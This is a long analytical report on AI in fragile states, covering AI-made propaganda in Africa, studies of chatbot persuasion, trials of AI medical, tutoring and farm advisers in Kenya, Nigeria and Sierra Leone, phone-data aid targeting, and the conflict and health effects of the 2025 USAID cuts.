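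A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate in Myanmar, and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) attributes this partly to users' limited knowledge of Facebook's rules and to local fonts that were incompatible with its systems. The mission did not estimate how much violence the posts had caused, but it called for an independent study of that question. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide data for Myanmar.

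UN investigators later concluded that some of the posts came from a single network of Facebook pages with clear ties to Myanmar's military. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), a report by IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, examined 43 pages that Facebook had removed in 2018, 37 of them for hiding who ran them. The pages contained thousands of hateful posts, shared administrators and internet addresses, and often published the same material within minutes of each other. The network could have reached millions of people, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

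In 2018 *The New York Times* reported that as many as 700 people had worked on the Myanmar military's Facebook campaign. A few officers with an AI model could now write as many posts. But soldiers carried out most of the violence against the Rohingya under orders, and they might well have done so without any posts. The campaign may have done more to make other citizens accept the attacks than to make anyone take part.

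Facebook's moderation has only partly improved. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tracked 232 Facebook posts, found between August 2025 and July 2026, that were serious enough that international law allows or requires restricting them. More than half disappeared before the group complained about them, though some users may have deleted their own. Complaints and appeals removed few of the rest, and over a third of the posts were still online after a month. The sample is not representative, because the group searched by keyword and took referrals from other organisations.

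The group also tried to measure whether recommendation systems were spreading hatred, but gave up after months because the platforms disclosed too little. Nearly a decade after the attacks, outsiders still cannot answer the question the UN raised in 2018.

### AI-made campaigns since 2023

One of the earliest AI-made campaigns in a war in a fragile state appeared in Sudan. In 2023 the BBC found that an anonymous TikTok account had posted dozens of "leaked recordings" of the former president, Omar al-Bashir, who had not appeared in public for a year. The recordings were apparently another man's broadcasts converted into Bashir's voice. They had hundreds of thousands of views, but the BBC could not establish who had made them or why.

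The best-documented operation concerning the Democratic Republic of Congo favoured its neighbour Rwanda. In *Old Despots, New Tricks* (2024), Morgan Wack, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University identified at least 464 accounts on X that had posted more than 650,000 messages, many of them written with AI tools such as ChatGPT. The accounts praised Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and joined arguments about the war in eastern Congo, where UN experts say Rwanda supports the M23 rebels. The researchers could not prove who ran the operation. Flooding a discussion with so many posts can hide critical ones even if nobody believes the flood. Few people in eastern Congo use X, so journalists and diplomats abroad were probably a more important audience.

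In the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, AI has mostly been used for political flattery. AI-generated videos in 2025 showed singers such as R. Kelly and Beyoncé performing invented songs in praise of Ibrahim Traoré, the army captain who took power in Burkina Faso in 2022. The videos drew millions of views, many from outside the country. Their makers probably included both admirers and people who wanted advertising money. Traoré was already popular with many young Africans, so view counts are a poor measure of how much support the videos added.

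Foreign governments are also involved. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, part of the US defence department, had counted 189 disinformation campaigns in Africa by early 2024, almost four times as many as two years earlier, and linked 80 of them to Russia. Part of the increase may be because more people were looking for campaigns. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to help make videos, including some that criticised France's role in Africa and praised Russia's.

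A fake can also have political effects that its maker never intended. In December 2025 a video of an invented coup in France drew more than 12 million views on Facebook. President Emmanuel Macron said that a worried African leader had written to ask him what was happening. A teenager in Burkina Faso had made the video while trying to earn money from AI videos. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) warn in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that synthetic media could undermine communication between governments during a crisis. In this case one message was enough to clear up the confusion, but two governments already close to war might not ask each other whether a video was real.

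None of these investigations measured an effect on behaviour. Views are easy to count, but a view may come from a bot, a foreigner or someone laughing at the video. This lack of evidence is a reason to doubt claims that AI propaganda has already transformed these conflicts, but it is much weaker evidence that the propaganda is harmless, because hardly anyone has tried to measure the harm with a method as good as the one used in Rwanda.

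### Can a chatbot change minds?

Experiments show that AI can persuade people who agree to talk to it. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. When the researchers told the models to use facts and evidence, opinions moved by an average of 10.6 points towards the position the model argued for. Where they checked again a month later, about two-fifths of the effect remained.

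Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Giving people more facts, or claims that looked like facts, worked much better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Further training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024. A militia could run a model that small on a laptop, and no company could cut off its access to the model.

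AI can now also persuade people better than expert humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters who had researched their topics and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved British participants' views by about 8 points, and AI moved them by about 13. Most of the advantage came from speed and length. AI wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to the human pace and length, AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. AI may therefore have less of an advantage where people read short messages on cheap phones and pay for every megabyte.

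Opinions are also easier to change than behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour too, but signing a petition takes a few seconds, whereas joining a militia can get a person killed.

A more realistic test produced a much smaller effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, but their views hardly changed. This may be because people who use a chatbot for recipes and homework give it few openings to talk about politics.

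Even the larger effects would be small when averaged across a whole population. In the OECD's fragile contexts, fewer than 43 percent of people are online. If a tenth of those online had a conversation that moved their opinion by 10 points, the national average would move by about 0.4 points, and by less than 0.2 a month later. A shift of that size could decide a very close election. But the average is a poor guide to the risk of violence, because RTLM seems to have done much of its damage through a small number of local leaders.

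The experiments also provide little evidence about how people respond when they mistrust the speaker. Most participants were paid volunteers in rich, peaceful countries, reading their own language. A Congolese farmer who has seen several governments lie may dismiss a chatbot entirely, or he may trust it more than any local politician because it belongs to no ethnic group. Abungu and colleagues think high trust in technology makes people in poorer countries more vulnerable to manipulation, which is plausible but needs testing in those countries.

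### Distrust, rumour and fact-checks

Low internet access protects fragile states from influence operations less than it seems to. In Rwanda, the radio station RTLM drew more people into militias by reaching neighbouring villages than by reaching their own. A false video could spread in the same way if one trader with a smartphone showed it at a market. People who heard about it second-hand would be unable to check the original.

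Habitual distrust can make influence operations either harder or easier. Rwandans distrusted the government's station, Radio Rwanda, and considered RTLM a credible source of news. Yanagizawa-Drott recounts that on the morning after the president's assassination, Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music while RTLM reported on events. People who distrust official sources still want news and may turn to whoever provides it.

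Distrust also varies between groups. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018), the political scientists Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas used differences in reception, much as the Rwandan study did, to study the effects of Russian television in Ukraine in 2014. They found that the broadcasts won votes for pro-Russian parties among people who already leaned towards Russia and, if anything, lost them votes among people who leaned the other way. Such propaganda can divide a country further even if almost nobody switches sides.

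Africa had 66 fact-checking organisations for 1.5 billion people in 2025, or one for every 23 million. Even a much larger number could not check everything AI can produce. Fact-checkers can still do some good by focusing on the rumours most likely to lead to violence and teaching people to recognise other rumours themselves.

A trial in South Africa suggests that regular fact-checks can teach people to recognise misinformation. Jeremy Bowles and four colleagues worked with the fact-checking organisation Africa Check to send people fact-checks by WhatsApp every two weeks for six months, some as short texts and others as podcasts. *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* (2025) reports that participants learned the content and also became better at spotting false claims they had not seen before. Short texts worked best. But participants received small rewards for correct quiz answers, and people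 without that incentive may not read the fact-checks. South Africa is also richer and more peaceful than most fragile states.

A trusted sender may make up for the lack of a reward. In Zimbabwe in 2020, Bowles and two other researchers had a well-known civil society group send accurate information about COVID-19 to its WhatsApp subscribers. The messages improved recipients' knowledge and, according to their survey answers, made them much more likely to follow lockdown rules. The recipients had chosen to subscribe, so the same message from the health ministry might have achieved less.

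Broadcasting can also persuade fighters to stop fighting. In central Africa, local radio stations urged members of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group notorious for abducting children, to come home. Some speakers were former fighters who assured listeners that they would be safe. The economists Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes compared places with different radio reception in *The Reach of Radio* (2020) and found that the broadcasts increased defections and reduced killings. AI could translate such messages into more languages at little cost, but using a cloned voice would be a serious mistake, because rebels would be risking their lives on the belief that the speaker was real.

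## Using AI to supply scarce expertise

An AI model that can write propaganda in Hausa can also explain a malaria test or a fertiliser dose in it. Many hopes for AI in fragile states rest on help of this kind, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. Fragile states lack doctors, teachers, agronomists and administrators.
2. AI can supply some of their expertise very cheaply.
3. Imperfect advice is worth much more to people who would otherwise get none.
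4. Fragile states therefore gain more from each user of AI than rich countries do.

Medical expertise is plainly scarce in poor countries. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in OECD countries. Low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists. It is less certain that AI can make up for the shortage, because advice only helps people who can tell whether it is good and have the means to follow it.

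### A century's progress in a decade

The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes that AI, if used well, could bring medical, legal, educational and farming services to billions of people in a decade instead of a century. This is a hope rather than a modelled estimate, but the shortage of doctors shows why someone might believe it. Sub-Saharan Africa would need 2.6 percent more doctors per person every year to reach the OECD's level in a century, and 29 percent more every year to reach it in a decade. No medical schools could train doctors that fast, but software could reach that many patients within the decade.

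The claim assumes that patients mainly lack good advice, and that software can provide it without a doctor. The first assumption has some support. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. But some of those patients probably died because the clinic had no drugs, a problem that advice cannot fix.

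### Medical advice in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi, has run the largest tests of AI medical advice in Africa. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. A tool called AI Consult reads an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to read a red warning before continuing.

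*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without an AI decision support tool. Doctors who read a sample of the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

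Agweyu and colleagues then ran a stricter test at Penda. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the AI group did slightly better, but again the difference could be due to chance. Officers with AI Consult wrote clearly better notes and treatment plans.

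The tool may still prevent failures. The best estimate is five fewer per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The AI model cost four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000, so if the best estimate is right, Penda paid the model's supplier only about $8 for each failure prevented.

A trial in Kano, in northern Nigeria, is more discouraging. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 visits to two private clinics. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after reading feedback from an AI model. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

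The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. University doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no clear increase in the number of infections and other conditions the plans would have detected. This casts some doubt on the first Penda study, whose reviewers also saw only the notes.

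### Why good advice can fail

In Kano, the AI's suggestions about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of all suggestions, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. Suppose an AI makes 300 suggestions, half good and half bad. A worker who follows 100 at random makes 50 good changes and 50 bad ones, so patients gain nothing overall. A worker who picks correctly three times out of four makes 75 good changes and 25 bad ones, but telling good advice from bad is itself a kind of expertise that fragile states are short of.

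Staff at Penda made the opposite mistake. Experts judged 92 percent of a sample of red warnings to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 20 percent of them. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified in just 28 percent of cases.

Business owners face the same difficulty. In a five-month trial, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave an AI business adviser to some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They report in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* that the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Businesses that were already weak did nearly 10 percent worse because of it, while strong ones may have done over 15 percent better.

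The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. For example, an adviser might suggest both lowering prices and buying a battery for power cuts. An owner with thin margins who lowers prices could lose money on every sale. The difference between the groups is direct evidence against the idea that people with the least expertise always gain the most.

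Better models should reduce the problem. These trials used models from 2025 or earlier, which made far more mistakes than the best models of late 2026. If only 10 percent of suggestions were bad, even a worker who chose among them at random would usually help the patient. But a model still depends on what the worker observes and writes down.

### Thin evidence, and where it is stronger

Trials like these are rare. The World Bank describes a review of 9,762 studies of AI in health care. Only 17 of them, or 0.2 percent, tested tools for frontline staff with real patients in poor settings and measured effects on patients' health or on the quality, quantity or cost of care. Some of the other studies may have measured such effects in rich hospitals, but 17 studies are still very few for governments to rely on.

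The evidence is stronger for reading medical images, which is a narrower task. In Bangladesh, AI that looks for eye damage from diabetes let clinics screen 39.5 percent more patients a day. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended software that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays. But at health camps in Nigeria, adding this software and portable X-ray machines to symptom checks found only eight more cases and raised costs considerably.

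### Tutors in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

AI tutoring has produced clearer gains than AI medical advice. In a World Bank study, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested an after-school English programme in nine state schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot for up to 12 sessions of 90 minutes, while teachers gave them opening prompts and kept them on task.

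Pupils who won a place by lottery scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who lost, and about 0.24 higher on the English part. A gain of 0.24 would move an average pupil ahead of about 59 percent of the others. De Simone and colleagues equate the overall gain to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, but that figure is large partly because pupils normally learn so little in a year.

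The result has two weaknesses. The pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from 18 more hours of supervised study. Also, only 759 of the 1,328 pupils in the lottery took the final test, including 64 percent of the winners and 50 percent of the losers. The gain remained positive when the researchers corrected for this, but its size is uncertain.

A later trial in Sierra Leone, reported in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), avoids both problems. It covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classes. Google and its partner Fab AI asked teachers in half the classes to use Google's chatbot in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. Those classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the rest. Pupils used the chatbot during lessons, so extra teaching time is unlikely to explain the difference. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their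 trials, lists 1,637 pupils at the end and no link between dropping out and using AI. Google was testing its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

These two programmes did better than most. The World Bank reports an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations across six studies in five countries. In a Turkish study, pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse after losing access than pupils who had never had one, apparently because they had let it do the work. A version with safeguards against this largely avoided the harm.

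### Farm advice by phone

Farm advice is especially cheap to deliver. The World Bank estimates that visits by advisers cost $30 to $35 per farmer per year, while a phone service in the Indian state of Odisha costs as little as 15 cents. A randomised evaluation found that the Odisha service increased harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits at least nine times its costs. However, the service began without AI, so this is stronger evidence for cheap advice than for AI.

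The figures for AI advisers are more impressive but less reliable. Farmers in seven African countries who used one called Virtual Agronomist had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who did not. But farmers who sign up for such a service may well be more skilled or have more money for fertiliser, which could explain part of the difference. A single mistake by an adviser, such as a wrong pesticide dose, can also ruin a family's harvest.

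### Finding the poor in Togo

AI can also help governments decide who should receive aid. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, Togo wanted to send cash to its poorest people but had no full register of who they were. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers* describes how researchers advised the government from March 2020. The rural part of the programme, called Novissi, worked in five steps:

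1. A model used satellite images to estimate which districts were poorest.
2. Researchers surveyed thousands of phone users about their living standards.
3. A second model learned which patterns of calls, texts and data use went with poverty.
4. That model estimated the poverty of every mobile subscriber in the country.
5. People in the poorest districts applied by phone, and those the model ranked as poorest received about $14 a month through their phones.

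*Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) estimates that using phone data to target aid wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than choosing whole districts would have. It also estimates that a full social registry, had one existed, would have done better.

### The Bangladesh test

In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) tested the method again in southern Bangladesh. They surveyed the spending of about 5,000 households, obtained phone records for those that agreed, and trained a model on 1,578 measures of phone use. They then checked how many of the poorest 21 percent of households each method would find.

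Phone data found 32 percent of them, a survey of assets such as roofs and furniture found 52 percent, and choosing at random would have found 21 percent. About 6 percent of households had no usable phone records, and only 45 percent of households thought the phone method was fair.

The World Bank calls this arguably a failure. GiveDirectly, the charity that paid out the money, reports that phone data did as well as survey methods, which is true of a ten-question survey but not of the fuller one. The results from Togo and Bangladesh are compatible, because in both countries phone data did better than a crude alternative (in Bangladesh, asking villagers to choose) but worse than detailed information about each household.

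Cost can still make phone data the better choice. If phone screening is free, the survey delivers more money to the poor only if

0.52 × (B − C) > 0.32 × B

where B is the total budget and C is the cost of the survey. This is true when the budget is more than 2.6 times the cost of the survey. Suppose surveying a region costs $400,000. With a budget of $800,000, phone data would get $256,000 to the poor and the survey $208,000. With a budget of $4 million, the survey would get them $1.87 million and phone data only $1.28 million. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone data would be the best method for up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes. It is most attractive in an emergency, or where fighting makes household visits impossible.

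### Forecasting war and famine

Forecasts could let governments and aid agencies act before a crisis. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, 2022) uses the topics of more than four million newspaper articles to estimate the risk of conflict. The hard problem is predicting wars in peaceful countries, where they rarely break out, so a model has few examples to learn from. Countries with recent fighting are much easier to identify as dangerous, but people can do that without AI.

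False alarms are also common. Of the 25 countries that the IMF coup model ranked as most at risk, 16 had no coup in 2020–22. Such a list is accurate enough for deciding where to send diplomats, but not for deciding whether to evacuate an embassy.

Hunger is easier to forecast because it builds over months. David Backer and Trey Billing (2021) found that more than 80 percent of projections for Africa by FEWS NET, a famine-warning service funded by the United States, proved correct, though a high success rate is easier to reach when conditions in most places change little between reports. AI can improve on older methods. Ananth Balashankar, Lakshminarayanan Subramanian and Samuel Fraiberger (2023) used 11.2 million news articles to improve district-level forecasts in 21 countries up to a year ahead.

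Better forecasts save lives only if someone acts on them. FEWS NET warned of a severe food crisis in Somalia from late 2010, but large-scale help arrived only after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. About 258,000 people died. Al-Shabaab was blocking aid agencies, and American counter-terrorism rules made donors cautious. In Sudan, researchers at Yale University used satellite images to warn for over a year that El Fasher was in danger, but nobody stopped the RSF from taking the city.

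Warnings work better when donors have agreed in advance what will trigger a payment. In July 2020, a flood forecast in Bangladesh triggered payments of about $53 each to more than 23,000 households. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) found that these households were 36 percent less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. The agencies had money ready and could reach people, and the forecast did not depend on a chatbot or a new AI model.

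### What AI tools need

AI tools bring little benefit without complements (electricity, connectivity, skills, data and institutions). Penda had most of these before it tried AI. It had used electronic records since 2017, and in 2019–20 it added simple reminders based on fixed rules. Together with other management improvements, the reminders raised its compliance with national treatment guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year. A clinic that still keeps paper notes might gain more from copying these steps than from buying an AI adviser.

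Suppose an AI medical adviser only helps when power, an internet connection, patient records, a competent health worker and the right medicine are all available. If each is available 80 percent of the time in a fragile state, independently of the others, all five are available together 33 percent of the time. If each is available 98 percent of the time, as in a rich country, all five are available together 90 percent of the time. The advice would have to be almost three times as valuable in the fragile state to do as much good per user. This is one reason fragile systems respond weakly to helpful shocks.

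Using AI to supply expertise usually also requires connectivity, electricity and trained staff, and some of these are easier to replace than others. Small models can run on a phone without a connection, and solar panels can power a clinic, but staff who can overrule a wrong answer take years to train. War can remove all of these at once. In February 2024, a communications blackout cut much of Sudan off from the mobile payments that people were using to buy food.

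### With and without the state

AI tools differ greatly in how much they depend on a working government.

| Tool | What it needs from the user | What it needs from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Farm adviser | A phone, and money for seed and fertiliser | Very little |
| Tutor | A shared computer and some supervision | Teachers and classrooms, if used in school |
| Medical adviser | A trained health worker | Medicines and hospitals for serious cases, unless a charity or company provides them |
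| Cash targeting | A phone and a mobile money account | Legal access to phone records, and usually the cash |
| Court or tax software | Almost nothing | Digital records and officials who use them |

A farmer in territory that Al-Shabaab controls could use a phone adviser even though no government adviser can visit. The tools near the top of the table are therefore the most useful in the weakest states. They help people cope without making the government any stronger.

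The tools near the bottom can strengthen a government that already functions. Kenya's courts used to take up to ten days to find a mediator, but software now finds one within a day in most cases. In Sierra Leone, software that manages medical supplies increased access to essential medicines by 19 percent. Both tools add to the state's infrastructural power by making better use of the people and supplies it already has.

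### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Renting expertise from abroad could discourage a country from developing its own. In a study of Polish clinics, doctors who had become used to AI found growths in 22 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28 percent before the clinics introduced AI. Other changes may explain part of the fall. At Penda, by contrast, the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent in the AI group, which suggests that staff were learning from the tool, though they may also have learned to write notes that did not trigger the warning.

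The danger is greater for a government than for a single clinic. If a health ministry stops training doctors because AI seems cheaper, it will need many years to rebuild the profession if its supplier raises prices or leaves. The World Bank warns that AI companies are charging below cost to win customers, and that free trials and exclusive contracts make it expensive to leave later. Foreign governments could also order companies to cut off a sanctioned country.

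Avoiding foreign suppliers can be dangerous too. In 2022 Ukraine dropped a ban on storing government data in the cloud and moved more than 100 state registries from computers within range of Russian missiles to foreign providers. This made it dependent on those companies, but its public services kept running while Russia destroyed buildings and equipment.

Ukraine could make that choice because it had many skilled programmers and officials who understood the systems. Open-weight models give poorer governments some protection, since no supplier can switch them off. Penda also designed AI Consult so that it could switch from one company's model to another's. But somebody has to test the new model, connect it to the records and notice when its advice is wrong. A ministry with no staff who can do this will still depend on its supplier, even if the model is free.

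## Governments that depend on aid and resource revenue

A health ministry that pays a foreign AI company for expertise can lose that expertise when the contract ends. Many fragile states already depend similarly on foreign aid to run their clinics, while others get most of their income from oil or minerals. AI could change both kinds of income.

In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, which gave researchers an unusually clear test of the effects of suddenly losing outside money. The damage to health was probably severe. Violence also rose in the places that had relied most on American aid, but it killed far fewer people than the damage to health did.

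### Measuring aid dependence

A state is aid-dependent when foreign aid pays for a share of public spending or basic services that the state could not soon replace. Researchers usually compare aid with national income, the government's budget or health spending, and how dependent a country appears varies greatly with the measure they choose.

| Country | Measure | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Aid compared with a year's output, 2025 | More than a fifth |
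| Somalia | Foreign grants in the federal budget, before the cuts | About two-thirds |
| Malawi and South Sudan | Health spending paid for from abroad | About 60% each |
| Nigeria | Aid compared with national income | About 1% |

Nigeria appears to depend very little on aid by this measure, yet many displaced people in its north-east rely on foreign food aid. Donors also fund much of charities' work directly, so a cut that closes hundreds of clinics may barely affect a government's budget.

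The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that health aid to Malawi from individual donor countries will fall by 50.8 percent between 2024 and 2026. If all foreign health funding fell by the same percentage, Malawi would lose about 30 percent of its health spending. The government and patients would have to spend 76 percent more on health than they do now to replace it.

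### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, to $174.3 billion, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). It was the largest fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent and accounted for three-quarters of the decline, but Germany, France, Britain and Japan also gave less. In June, the OECD projected a further fall of 6.9 percent in 2026.

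Fragile states in sub-Saharan Africa are losing more aid than most. The OECD projects that their aid from individual donor countries will fall by 37.9 percent between 2024 and 2026. The figures for particular countries and sectors are rough because the OECD assumes that each donor still divides its aid as it did in 2024.

In 2025 Ukraine lost 91 percent of its American aid but received more aid in total than the year before, because European Union institutions provided $34.6 billion, much of it in loans. Including EU money, Ukraine received more aid that year than all the least developed countries combined. No other fragile state had a replacement donor on that scale.

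The American cuts were also sudden. President Donald Trump ordered a pause on foreign aid on 20 January 2025, and four days later his administration told almost every programme to stop work. *Aid shocks and political conflict* (Graham, 2026) reports that USAID's spending then fell to 3 percent of its usual level until 10 March. The administration cancelled thousands of contracts, and payments on many of the others stalled again until mid-June. It closed the agency on 1 July.

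The cancelled contracts made up about 34 percent of USAID's programmes by value. The often-quoted figure of 83 percent is the share by number, and many of those programmes were small.

### Services and deaths

Health programmes lost money that few governments could replace quickly. The Center for Global Development (2025), an American research institute, reports that cancelled USAID contracts had supported HIV treatment for an estimated 2.3 million people. In Yemen, American cuts ended food aid for 2.4 million people. Nigeria's parliament was unusually quick to add $200 million to the health budget, but American health aid to the country may have fallen by about $500 million.

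HIV treatment held up better than many had feared. The Financial Express' *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls 18%* reports that total HIV resources fell by only 6 percent in 2025, because some countries spent more of their own money. UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) puts AIDS-related deaths that year at 570,000, among the lowest figures in over 30 years.

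This is good evidence that some governments absorbed part of the shock, but it may be too early to see the full harm. Frontline AIDS's *UNAIDS report raises urgent questions* points out that prevention and testing suffered more than treatment. People who catch HIV because prevention was cut usually die of it years later, if at all.

Nobody has a direct count of deaths from the cuts, since many poor countries don't register most deaths. The Center for Global Development estimates the number by dividing the money cut by the cost of saving a life, which it puts at $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian aid. Compared with 2024, American spending fell by $3.1 billion on health and $1.9 billion on humanitarian relief, which implies about a million deaths in 2025. If the cuts are measured against 2023, when health spending was lower, the estimate is about 510,000.

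The method assumes that the cuts hit programmes of average value and that nobody else filled the gaps. Both assumptions make the estimate too high, because the administration spared some life-saving work and some governments stepped in. But the chaos probably made the remaining aid less effective. The true toll for 2025 is very uncertain, though it is probably in the hundreds of thousands.

Some larger forecasts are less credible. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, a 2025 study in *The Lancet*, projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. It compared death rates in countries that received different amounts of American aid and concluded that USAID had prevented almost 92 million deaths between 2001 and 2021.

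Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) calculates that, even after allowing for ageing populations, this estimate would credit USAID with 58 percent of the world's progress against early death. That is hard to believe, given that economic growth, vaccines and other donors also saved lives. Reason also cites a fall in deaths in Egypt in May 2025, but one month of data from a middle-income country is almost no evidence about Somalia.

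*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a later study from the same research institutions, covers every donor and projects 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of 6.2 to 12.6 million. It assumes aid falls 10.6 percent a year, according to AAP's *21 Asian Countries Among 93 Worldwide at Risk*. This forecast is more plausible but still rests on a correlation between aid and death rates.

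Afghanistan suffered a more extreme loss of aid. Before the Taliban took power in August 2021, foreign grants paid for about three-quarters of public spending. Most of this money stopped within days, the United States froze the central bank's reserves, and output fell by about a fifth that year. The Taliban still kept control, partly because they had just defeated their main rivals and were good at collecting customs duties.

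### Does losing aid cause violence?

In the classic study of this question, Richard Nielsen and four colleagues (2011) examined aid and armed conflict between 1981 and 2005 and found that severe drops in aid made new conflicts more likely. In their explanation, a government that loses aid can't afford to buy off rebels now. It can promise to pay them later, but the rebels know it may break the promise once aid returns, so they fight while the government is weak.

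Giving aid can provoke violence too. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston (2014) studied a large development programme in the Philippines that was open only to municipalities below a poverty threshold. Those that barely qualified had many more conflict casualties than those that barely missed out, mostly because insurgents attacked while officials were preparing the projects. The insurgents apparently feared that a successful programme would cost them popular support. In a later study, the same researchers found that cash payments to poor Filipino families reduced conflict, perhaps because the payments were harder to sabotage.

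The older evidence on losing aid had a serious weakness, because donors often withdraw when they see trouble coming, and the withdrawal then looks like the cause. The American cuts avoid this problem because Trump's decision had nothing to do with events in any particular African district.

Several teams have used this opportunity. Graham registered his method before analysing the data, so he could not choose whichever method gave the most striking result. *Aiding peace or conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) compared African regions with different histories of USAID support, and *Aid, Interrupted* (Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava, 2026) compared whole countries. The Center for Global Development's *US Aid Cuts Fueled Conflict in Africa* extended an earlier version of the country comparison to the end of 2025.

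| Study | Places compared | Change where dependence was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Graham | Areas of 17 countries with serious conflict | 40% more conflict events in six months |
| Rohner and colleagues | 870 African regions | 12.3% more conflict events |
| Tan and colleagues | 44 African countries | 12% more battles at first, but no clear change in all conflict combined |
| Center for Global Development | Over 700 African regions | About 5% more conflict events and deaths |

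Graham's figure is the largest partly because he chose countries that already had serious conflict. He also compared areas where American aid was worth at least 2 percent of local income with areas where it was worth less than 1 percent. After he allowed for imperfect matching between the areas, the plausible range ran from almost no effect to about twice his main estimate. For more than half of the aid whose location he could identify, he had to rely on documents about where the organisation running the project usually worked.

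Together, the studies are good evidence that the cuts increased violence, though not by much in absolute terms. The Center for Global Development's estimate implies roughly 1,000 extra conflict deaths in Africa in 2025. Even the low estimate of deaths from lost health and humanitarian aid is about 500 times as high.

Raleigh (2025), in *Video explainer effect of Trump's USAID cuts on global conflict rates*, predicted that the cuts would probably not change global levels of violence. She may well have been right, since a small increase in some African regions hardly affects the world total.

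Tan and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from countries with low state capacity and high corruption. Violence also rose less where the law limited leaders' power, according to Harris Public Policy's *Sudden USAID cuts fueled rising conflict across Africa, new study finds* (2026). These results show that weak states are more sensitive to a loss of aid, but not that they amplify it, since there was only one shock to study.

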